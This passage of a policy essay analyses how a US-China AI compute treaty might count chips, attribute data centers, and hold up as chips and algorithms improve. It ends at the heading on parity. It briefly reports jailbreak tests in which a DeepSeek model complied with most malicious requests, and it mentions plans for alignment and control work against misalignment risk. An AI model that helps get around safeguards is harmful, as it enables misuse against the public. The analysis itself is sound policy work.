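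In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one participant also favored tight limits on the supply of chips and guessed that these could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. For a long agreement between rivals, limiting production looks safer than promising to destroy it later, because nobody has to carry out an attack during a crisis.

### Which unit suits which rule

A freeze on chip stocks is the easiest to check, but each side would still need some production to replace worn-out chips. Freezing only training runs makes sense as a short stopgap, before much unused compute builds up.

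The safety argument for a common ceiling applies mainly to training runs. If the governments want equal national stocks, they also have to limit chip production, or the leader will regain its advantage soon after the agreement ends.

A fixed ratio needs limits on both chip stocks and chip production, much as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined tonnage limits with a ten-year building holiday. A 7.5 to 1 ratio in stocks would not last long after the agreement collapsed if one side could produce 25 times as much as the other.

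Extra room for the weaker side is easiest to manage as an annual allowance of new chips, which the parties could reduce on a schedule, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

A capability threshold requires counting training runs only to decide which models to test. A threshold meant to last many years also needs a limit on chip production, because a ban on dangerous models does not stop the build-up of chips that could train them.

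## Whose data centers count toward a national limit

An American company can own a data center in Malaysia, fill it with chips made in Taiwan and rent all of it to a company in Beijing. Two governments that limit national stocks or production have to decide which country's total should include that site. In the 75-to-10 example, another 15 units of the world's compute are in neither country, and the two sides could argue over all of them.

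### Four answers for one data center

Suppose the Malaysian site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, or half a unit.

Counting by location makes a data center in Malaysia Malaysian, so an agreement between the United States and China doesn't limit it. Location is the easiest test to check because buildings don't move. The shares used in the 75-to-10 example are also roughly based on location, since they come from trade records of where chips went. But a country that has reached its limit can get around it by building data centers abroad.

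Counting data centers by owner means that an American company's data center abroad counts toward the US limit. This stops companies from escaping a limit by building abroad, but a sale to a foreign buyer can quickly shift the data center to another country's count, even though the chips stay where they are.

Counting by user makes the data center Chinese. This comes closest to measuring who benefits from the chips, but tenants change, and inspectors would need the operator's customer records. It may also be unclear who the user is. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for a Brazilian bank, the cloud company, the model's developer or the bank could count as the user.

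Counting by control assigns the site to whoever can switch it off or cut off its supplies. That country is mostly the United States, because the owner can end the tenant's access within minutes and the US government can block replacement chips. But Malaysia also has some control, because its government can cut the power or seize the building.

How much the choice matters depends on how much compute Chinese companies rent, which nobody knows. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, with the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. It also cites a simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, that produced an estimate of about 1 million.

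A million is 5 units. The table assumes that all 5 are in American-owned sites in third countries and that the other 10 units outside the two countries belong to neither side.

| Count by | The Malaysian site belongs to | Totals (United States / China) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | 75 / 10 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Owner | United States | 80 / 10 | 8 to 1 |
| User | China | 75 / 15 | 5 to 1 |
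| Control | Mostly the United States | 80 / 10 | 8 to 1 |

ChinaTalk's analysts think rentals of this size would increase China's access to compute by at least 80%. That implies China has at most 1.25 million H100-equivalents of its own. With the 2 million assumed here, the increase is 50%. If Chinese companies rented 9 million, the top of the range, they would be using 55 units in all, and any limit based on location would be meaningless.

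The Institute for Progress's estimates of the American lead over China vary widely with the counting method. Its figure for American production in 2026, cited by Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute, is equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. The American figure must cover chips that American companies design, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Its projection of the compute each country would add this year, mentioned earlier, gave the United States a lead of only 10 to 1 with smuggling and 31 to 1 without. American-designed chips that end up in China count for the United States in the first comparison and for China in the second.

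Control best predicts what would happen if an agreement collapsed. The American owners could lock out their Chinese tenants, and a balance of 75 to 15 by user would become 80 to 10 within a day. Control over chip supply takes effect much more slowly, because a delivered chip keeps running without its maker's help.

A limit on training runs is better applied to the user of a data center, since the danger comes from whoever is training the model. If a Chinese company trains a forbidden model in an American-owned data center in Malaysia, it makes little sense to charge the violation to the American owner alone, although the owner should have to report large jobs.

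Under a freeze, each government will also want a broad count on the baseline date, because that raises its limit, and a narrow count afterwards. China could ask for its 5 rented units to count in the baseline, giving it a limit of 15, then argue a year later that rented chips should count toward the limit of the owner's country. It could then have 15 units at home and go on renting. The agreement therefore has to use the same test for the baseline and the limit.

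### The 2025 Diffusion Framework

The United States has already had to decide which country compute belongs to when writing its export rules. Its most elaborate attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. The framework required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany, could get chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Everyone else, including Malaysia and the Gulf states, faced quotas.

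For large cloud companies, the framework counted computing power by owner and then limited where it could be located. A trusted American company had to add up all the AI computing power that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. It could place no more than 50% of the total outside the United States, no more than 25% outside the favored countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

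A company with 1 million H100-equivalents would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia. To own the 100,000-chip site in the example, a company would have needed at least 1.4 million worldwide. These limits work like a fixed ratio inside each company, because a company can get more capacity in Malaysia by building more at home.

Each country in the middle group also had its own quota. Chips sold there under ordinary licenses could not exceed about 50,000 H100s through 2027, or twice that if the government gave security assurances. Companies that passed a security review had separate allowances in each country, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security set those allowances to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. In effect,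 this gave other countries room to grow while preserving an American lead.

Under the framework, trusted companies needed permission to train the most advanced models for customers based outside the favored countries, but they could rent out computing power for running models, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*. They also had to report twice a year how many chips they had at each facility. A compute agreement would need much the same report to set a baseline.

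Chip companies opposed the framework. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025) complained that its quotas covered mainstream products regardless of how customers would use them or how large a cluster they were building. In May 2025, four months after the framework was published, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The quotas were never in force long enough to show whether percentage limits on companies would work, but the episode does show that a change of government can quickly end the quotas one power sets for other countries.

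### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary has needed an American license to buy advanced chips, even if it is in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement on May 31, 2026, after confusion over which rules still applied following the Diffusion Framework's collapse. According to Quartz (2026), the question behind the restatement was whether Chinese companies with operations in places like Malaysia had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without licenses. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales also depends on where the parent company is headquartered (Federal Register, 2026).

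A Chinese company needed a license to own a data center in Malaysia but could rent an identical one without a license, because the Bureau did not consider providing computing power over a network to be an export. A law firm's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, explains that the Bureau gave this advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014.

*Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Megaspeed's chips belong to neither power if a limit counts them by owner. The chips it rents to these customers are Chinese if counted by user and American if counted by supply. Investigators have also looked into whether its chips reached China, which Megaspeed denies. Because chips might be moved in this way, even a count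 by location needs inspectors to check that they stay where their owners say they are.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 counts by user. It requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Malaysian site has more than 130 times that threshold. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wants to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments.

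The same rule also counts by location and owner. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The American owner of the Malaysian site could therefore be exempt from this requirement but still fail the remote-access test because of its tenant.

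Compute already in use is harder to deal with. Data centers that were serving Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Earlier guidance was more lenient. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in May the Bureau told "bona fide operators", a term it did not define, that they could keep using the advanced chips they already had. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's claims about past rentals contestable. An agreement that changed how compute is attributed would face the same problem with every existing lease.

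The threshold can also be avoided, because it applies only to a single data center or to several that share work as one system. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s at each of 100 unconnected sites would have 75,000 H100s and might never trigger it. This arrangement would be poor for training a large model but would work well for running finished ones. A treaty that counted by user would work better if it added up all the chips a company rents, wherever they are. Cloud companies would have to share customer records with inspectors to make this possible.

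### Counting allies

So far the 10 units in third countries that Chinese companies don't rent have counted toward neither side. Beijing is unlikely to accept that if many of them are in Japan, Taiwan and Europe, and Chinese negotiators could quote American analysts, who often count these places on the American side. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) treats the democracies' computing power as a shared strategic asset, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares China with "US plus G7+1".

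The next table counts data centers by location and assigns all 15 units outside the two countries to the American side. This is the most that allies could add. The real figure would be lower because some of those units are in countries that are not allies.

| | Allies left out | All 15 units counted as American |
|---|---|---|
| Present balance | 75 / 10 | 90 / 10 |
| Cut by the American side under a common ceiling of 40 | 35 | 50 |
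| China's limit at a ratio of 0.4, with the American side staying level | 30 | 36 |
| Third-country compute after two years of 2.6-fold growth, with the two powers frozen | 101 | 15 |

The last row matters most. If a freeze applied only to the United States and China, compute elsewhere would pass the American total in about 20 months. Much of the new capacity would probably belong to American companies, which would have nowhere else to put their chips, so leaving allies out would probably defeat the freeze.

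The United States and the Soviet Union argued for decades over a similar question, whether allies' weapons should count toward a national limit. In 1972, Moscow counted nine British and French missile submarines alongside America's and declared that if the NATO allies built more, it could add the same number to its own fleet. Washington rejected the claim, and the agreement left out the allied submarines, but it gave the Soviet Union a higher limit than the United States, which made the omission easier for Moscow to accept. Moscow then dropped its demand for compensation to get the equal ceilings of 1974.

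The Soviet Union made the demand again in the talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep only 162 such missiles there, matching the British and French total. Washington replied that it could not bargain over other governments' weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the demand in 1986, and the 1987 treaty scrapped the two powers' medium-range missiles without limiting British and French forces. Vladimir Putin raised the issue again in 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in New START.

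The United States therefore won this argument repeatedly, but it would have a weaker case on compute. Nine submarines were about 15% of the 62 that the Soviet Union was allowed, so it could give way without losing much. The 15 units of compute outside the two countries are one and a half times China's entire stock. Britain and France also decided for themselves whether to fire their missiles, whereas an American cloud company can switch its data center in Japan to serving American customers within hours. Chips that a Japanese company owns and runs are much more like the British submarines.

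It is sensible to count data centers by owner. American-owned sites in allied countries would count toward the American limit, but sites owned by allied companies would not. Washington and Beijing could treat the allied companies' sites as Moscow proposed in 1972, excluding present capacity but letting China match any growth. If allied-owned compute grew from 5 units to 13, China's limit would rise by 8. Washington would then have a reason to ask its allies for restraint, without having to sign the agreement on their behalf.

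Some places need special terms. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not sign a text that listed Taiwan's data centers as American or as those of a separate country. It might even ask to count them toward China's total, which would raise China's baseline with chips it can't use. Naming companies instead of territories might avoid the problem. The Gulf states, unlike Japan, are not treaty allies of the United States, and they do business with both powers, so a data center there should count according to its owner and tenant. The Diffusion Framework's list of favored countries would be a poor definition of an ally, since it left out Poland, a NATO member.

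### Double counting and reflagging

If Washington counts by owner and Beijing by user, both totals include the 5 rented units, giving the United States 80 units and China 15. With the other 10 units outside the two countries, the world total would come to 105 units instead of 100. Each government could instead leave the rented units out, Washington because it doesn't use them and Beijing because it doesn't own them. Both would have an incentive to do that once limits were in force.

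A joint register could prevent this by listing each chip once, under one country, and recording rentals separately in chip-hours. It would have to specify which party determines a chip's country, because a single site can involve many. The Diffusion Framework noted that different companies may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and use the computing power. It made the chips' owner responsible for the application and, if another company was the operator, required that company to have a separate authorization.

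The register would also have to track chips that move. Under the framework, a company's chips stopped counting toward its allowance if they broke or if the company relocated or resold them. That is reasonable for one company's quota, but in a treaty every chip that leaves one account has to enter another or be verified as scrapped.

Owners could try to change a site's nationality on paper, as shipping companies do by registering ships under another country's flag. An American company at its limit might sell its Malaysian site to a local firm and lease it back. A Chinese company might set up a new parent in Singapore. American rules trace ownership through subsidiaries to the ultimate parent, which covers the simplest versions, but they would not cover a real sale with a long lease. Counting chips under any lease longer than, say, a year as the tenant's would cover such sales, but would also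 treat some ordinary cloud contracts as ownership.

The SALT II treaty had a broader safeguard, a promise not to get around its limits through other states. An AI agreement could include the same promise, but it would need examples of what counts as evasion. Otherwise the two governments would argue over whether each new data center in Johor or Abu Dhabi was an ordinary business investment or a way around the limit.

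### What host states would want

A treaty between the United States and China would not give either country the right to inspect data centers in Malaysia. The same problem arose with the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, because the United States had chosen bases for its missiles in five European countries. Those five countries signed a separate agreement with the United States that allowed Soviet inspectors onto the bases. Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates could sign a similar agreement for data centers, but they would expect something in return.

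A host country with its own national limit would not want foreign tenants to use it up, so it would prefer to count data centers toward the limit of the owner's or user's country. A host that wanted to attract investment might prefer to have no limit and let both powers' companies build there, which the two powers would need to prevent. Hosts would probably also want a share of the computing power for their own companies, and a promise that a dispute between Washington and Beijing won't leave their data centers idle.

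Host countries have some bargaining power. Harithas (2025) called it naive to presume that the Diffusion Framework's middle group would "meekly accept dependency". He expected those countries to try to join the favored group or drift toward China, and said some might act as a bloc. Host countries can also threaten to seize the chips. The framework required trusted companies to have procedures to prevent anyone from doing so, and it made some authorizations depend on an arrangement between the host government and Washington. If a host government can take over a site, counting that site as American overstates what Washington controls.

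## Which limits last as chips and algorithms improve

Over a five-year agreement, a limit on the number of chips will allow more computation as chips improve, and a limit on FLOP will allow better models as developers learn to train them more efficiently.

### Every rule run forward five years

The next table starts from 75 and 10 units and makes four assumptions:

- A stock with no limit on it grows 2.6-fold a year.
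- The newest chips double in speed every two years, and both sides keep swapping old chips for the newest.
- Algorithmic efficiency triples every year on both sides.
- Under the fixed ratio, the parties double both limits three times in five years. The common ceiling is 600 from the start, which is where the leader's limit ends up under the ratio.

The last column multiplies each stock by 243, the gain from five years of tripling.

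| Rule | Years until each side reaches its limit (leader / laggard) | Stocks after five years | Gap | Effective stocks after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, counted in H100-equivalents | 0 / 0 | 75 / 10 | 65 | 18,000 / 2,400 |
| Freeze, counted in chips | 0 / 0 | 424 / 57 | 367 | 103,000 / 14,000 |
| Common ceiling of 600 | 2.2 / 4.3 | 600 / 600 | None | 146,000 / 146,000 |
| Fixed ratio of 7.5 to 1 | 0 / 0 | 600 / 80 | 520 | 146,000 / 19,000 |
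| Extra room of 15 | 0 / 1 | 75 / 25 | 50 | 18,000 / 6,100 |
| Capability threshold, or a cap on training runs only | No limit on stocks | 8,900 / 1,190 | 7,700 | 2.2 million / 290,000 |

Under the fixed ratio, three doublings take the leader from 75 units to 600 and the laggard from 10 to 80. The leader has obeyed the agreement and still has 7.5 times as much, but the gap has grown from 65 units to 520. A laggard that worries about how many drones or software agents its rival can run will care more about the gap than the ratio.

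With a common ceiling of 600, the leader reaches the limit after 2.2 years, when the laggard has 80. The laggard reaches it 2.1 years later. This delay is the same for any ceiling above both starting stocks, because it depends only on the starting ratio and their shared growth rate. If export controls held the laggard to 50% growth a year, it would have 76 units after five years and would not reach 600 until year ten, so the ceiling would restrict only the leader for about eight years.

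A freeze on the number of chips fails because either side can replace weak chips with stronger ones. A Chinese company that swapped an H20 for an H200 would multiply its capacity almost sevenfold, and inspectors would still count one chip. By the fifth year, both sides would have more than five times their original computing capacity while fully complying with the freeze.

Even under the strict freeze, better methods raise the leader's effective stock to 18,000, about twice the 8,900 it would have after five years of unrestricted chip buying with the methods available at signing.

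### How fast methods improve

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, the gain after three years is 27-fold, so a run at a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP is then equivalent to a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at signing.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the study, warns that a wide range of rates fits the data. The study covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the progress since then has come from later stages.

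Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects studies with central estimates between threefold and twentyfold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute others need to match a given capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

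Efficiency in running models matters too, since most chips are used for that rather than for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms alone would have cut it about threefold a year.

This is how much compute, at signing-date efficiency, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would be worth at different rates:

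| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^29 |
| 20-fold | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^30 |

The largest numbers here assume that such rates last five years, and nobody knows whether they could. But the strictest published ceiling is a thousandth of the loosest, and tenfold annual gains would make up that difference in three years. Threefold gains would take a little over six.

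A low limit may weaken more slowly than this, because some improvements help only in large training runs. The 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) could account for less than a hundredfold of it at small scales. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Both small-scale results come from runs far below 10^24 FLOP, and neither includes later stages of training.

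### The acceleration in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

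Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. The new pace may also be temporary. LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied that period's research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

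The slow earlier trend is also misleading, because loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while post-training greatly improved the models.

Separate evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, which told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). One condition is that overall progress in capabilities runs at twice its fastest earlier pace. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, two years of threefold gains would fit into one year, for a ninefold gain. That is close to Epoch AI's guess of ten, so tenfold is a reasonable fast case for comparing the rules.

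### What a faster rate does to each rule

With no agreement, if each side's computing hardware grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, its effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year. A strict hardware freeze cuts that to threefold, which leaves 53% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, the freeze cuts growth from 26-fold to tenfold and leaves 71%. A freeze may slow progress somewhat more than this, since researchers need chips for experiments, but it still prevents a smaller share of progress when algorithms improve faster.

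Such gains weaken a high common ceiling more. At tenfold gains, the leader's effective compute would rise a hundredfold in about 17 months, well before it had enough chips to reach 600 units.

Under a fixed ratio, the gap in effective compute grows faster when chips and algorithms improve faster. After five years, the gap is about 126,000 baseline units if their combined gains are threefold a year, and 52 million if they are tenfold.

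Any extra compute the leader allows the laggard can do more as chips and algorithms improve. An allowance of 15 units is equivalent to 405 baseline units after three years if efficiency triples each year, and to 15,000 if it rises tenfold each year. The leader's 75 units grow by the same factor, so this is mostly a problem if the leader fears what the laggard could do with a certain amount of effective compute, regardless of how much the leader has.

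A capability threshold doesn't go out of date, but it gets easier to cross. In the earlier example, the forbidden model takes the leader 24 days to train and the laggard six months. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years the leader could train it in about a day and the laggard in about a week, with no new chips. The gap between them would shrink from more than five months to six days. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, a compute tripwire with a hundredfold margin would last two years.

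### Whom better methods favor

Methods spread, and copying a result is easier than discovering it. A follower knows that the result is possible, can often read how others got it, and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of that model's training compute. MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year is for this kind of catching up. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given model halves every two to three months.

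A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result relied on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowered the high estimate from about 57-fold to 44-fold and left the low one at 16-fold. The reader predicted that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold over the following year. MIRI's author also thought that quite likely, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the speed of progress.

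The side with more compute can run more experiments, including the large ones that show whether an idea works at full scale. It may also gain more from the same idea. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

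Epoch AI reports that in small experiments, moving from an older design to the transformer, the basis of today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If another invention followed the same pattern, a side whose runs were 7.5 times as large would get about 2.3 times the efficiency gain, making its effective compute advantage about 17 to 1. This extrapolates far from tiny models, but it shows how a ratio written in chips could understate the leader's advantage.

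Patel and Han think better data may help large models less than small ones, which would favor the laggard. But they also think better model designs helped mainly by making very large amounts of compute usable at all, which favors the leader.

Even methods that eventually spread completely take time to spread. Suppose the side that is behind gets each improvement six months late. If methods improve threefold a year, a freeze at 75 and 10 gives the leader an effective compute advantage of 13 to 1. If they improve tenfold, the advantage is 24 to 1. With equal stocks, it would be 1.7 to 1 or 3.2 to 1. Faster research can therefore upset the balance even if neither side adds chips and the delay stays at six months.

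Gains from better chips and algorithms probably spread most evenly under a low common cap on training runs. Both sides then train at the same scale, and neither can use improvements that work only in larger runs. Limits on chip stocks alone let the leader keep benefiting from its larger scale.

### Repairs

The parties could lower the FLOP limit automatically, for instance by a factor of three every year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. But they would have to guess in advance how fast algorithmic efficiency will improve. If it rises tenfold a year, the permitted effective compute still grows 3.3-fold annually. If it only doubles, the permitted effective compute shrinks by a third each year.

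Automatic cuts also make enforcement harder. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 27 days to reach the reduced limit. To keep that time at two years, inspectors would have to monitor anything more powerful than 0.6 of an H100. The largest unmonitored cluster would shrink to a single chip after about two and a half years of cuts.

Most drafts rely on scheduled reviews instead. Miotti's treaty calls for yearly reviews. An international agency would adjust the limits, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, but the treaty only commits the parties to negotiate about creating that agency. Scher and colleagues' draft also lets the parties change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, though the United States and China could each veto a change.

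If each side has a veto, a government that wants a looser limit only has to refuse every change and wait. The drafters could reverse this by having the limit drop to a third of its current level whenever a review ends without agreement. The government that wanted more room would then have to bargain for it, and might also ask for an escape clause like the one in the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

Resetting the baseline means taking a new inventory every few years and recalculating the limits from it. If a freeze counts chips, inspectors could use a reset to lower the number each side may hold as chips get faster. The side that had upgraded more would lose more and would probably object. A reset that accepted current holdings would reward whichever side had grown most and bring back the rush to buy chips before the count.

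Limits in units of chip performance avoid most of this, because replacing two slow chips with one that is twice as fast leaves the total unchanged. But they don't account for better algorithms, and the unit can go out of date. By Li's measure, capacity to run AI agents has recently grown much faster than plain 8-bit compute. If that difference persisted, a unit of 8-bit compute would do about 1.8 times as much useful work each year as the year before, so the formula would need its own reviews.

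A limit could also apply to a model's performance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and discussing the drawbacks. Governments could write the same measure into a treaty. A developer that reached the forbidden loss with less compute would still break the limit, so better pretraining methods would not weaken it.

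Post-training would weaken some limits, because it can make a model more capable without lowering its loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It also reports Anthropic's worry that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, or use the waiting time to find better training methods.

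In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, capability scores still rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. A cap on loss might therefore at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a cap gave them a reason to concentrate on post-training. Developers could also cheat by making a model's predictions look worse. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be very capable.

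Limits on research would slow the efficiency gains themselves. If they cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would match a run of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP today, instead of 2.7 × 10^25. Scher and colleagues would enforce such limits partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The limits would have to cover work on data, since a ban on new model designs alone would have missed about two-thirds of the progress in Patel and Han's experiment, measured on a log scale. But companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI also routinely filter and clean data.

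| Repair | Who could block it | What happens if talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cuts to the FLOP limit | Neither side alone after signing, except by withdrawing | The cuts continue, even if the schedule is wrong |
| Scheduled reviews | Either side | The old number stays and permits more each year |
| New baselines | The side that would lose most from the new count | The old baseline stays |
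| Limits in chip performance | Either side, when the formula needs updating | The old formula stays and misses new kinds of improvement |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Either side, by rejecting the test data or withholding models | The cap stays, and progress moves to post-training |
| Limits on research | Either side, by obstructing inspectors or refusing to widen the definition | The existing ban stays, and new methods fall outside it |

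Lowering a cap on training runs automatically for the first two or three years, while also limiting research, seems to be the best way to keep the cap effective. Limits on chip stocks need to be measured in units of performance from the first day, because both sides will start replacing chips almost immediately.

### How the rules rank in the model

These rankings come from the model, with no repairs, and depend on its assumptions. For equal efficiency gains on both sides, the table shows how long the leader's effective compute takes to grow a hundredfold, and a longer time means a more stable limit. In the last column, the leader finds and uses more improvements, so its efficiency rises fourfold a year while the laggard's rises threefold. A lower ratio in that column means a more stable limit, because the laggard has less reason to demand new terms.

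| Rule | Years to a hundredfold rise, at threefold gains | Years to a hundredfold rise, at tenfold gains | Effective ratio after five years if the leader gains faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze in H100-equivalents | 4.2 | 2.0 | 32 to 1 |
| Extra room of 15 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 13 to 1 |
| Freeze in chips | 3.2 | 1.7 | 32 to 1 |
| Fixed ratio of 7.5 to 1 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 32 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 600 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 4 to 1 |
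| Capability threshold | 2.2 | 1.4 | 32 to 1 |

At threefold gains, the freeze in H100-equivalents and the extra-room rule tie for first, followed by the freeze in chips, the fixed ratio, the common ceiling and the capability threshold. It comes last only because this measure is based on compute, and the threshold would do better if the tests for dangerous abilities were reliable.

At tenfold gains, the ranking of the rules hardly changes, but only about seven months separate the best rule from the worst. The choice of repair therefore matters more than the choice of rule.

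If the leader gains faster, the common ceiling ranks first, extra room ranks second, and the other four tie for last. The ceiling does poorly in the other two cases because of the level at which it is set. A common ceiling of 75 would tie for first at both threefold and tenfold gains and would still give a ratio of 4 to 1 in the last column.

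## Whether a lead or parity is safer under limits

In the examples above, the leader still has at least three times the laggard's compute after five years under every rule except a common ceiling. Some people would want to keep that gap because it gives the country they trust extra time to be careful. Others think a large gap would frighten the laggard into sabotage or reckless development.

### The case for keeping a lead

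A developer that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend six months fixing a safety problem and still be first, which a developer two weeks ahead can't do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the same argument about countries. Anthropic wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, which it thinks would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for advanced AI. In a neck-and-neck race, it expects companies to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments to avoid regulating for fear of falling behind.

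Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, and provide little evidence about whether a developer could keep control of a much more capable one. Anthropic also competes with these companies and would benefit from the tighter chip controls it recommends.

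The paper also argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could do much of that work instead. Anthropic would therefore fear a Chinese lead even if every model were perfectly safe. A cap on training runs doesn't address this worry, because a government with more chips can use the same model to watch more people.

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to slow down and work on safety. The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, also describes a plan called "Burn the Lead", in which the United States pauses alone for a few months to work on alignment and control, just as AI is about to take over AI research. The United States has no verified deal with China and doesn't sabotage Chinese projects. The AI Futures Project considers this plan better than a full race but still bad, partly because a few months is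 probably too short.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that strong international cooperation would allow ten years for safety work, a lead secured by the US government would allow one to three years, and a leading company's own head start would allow two to nine months.

### The case for parity

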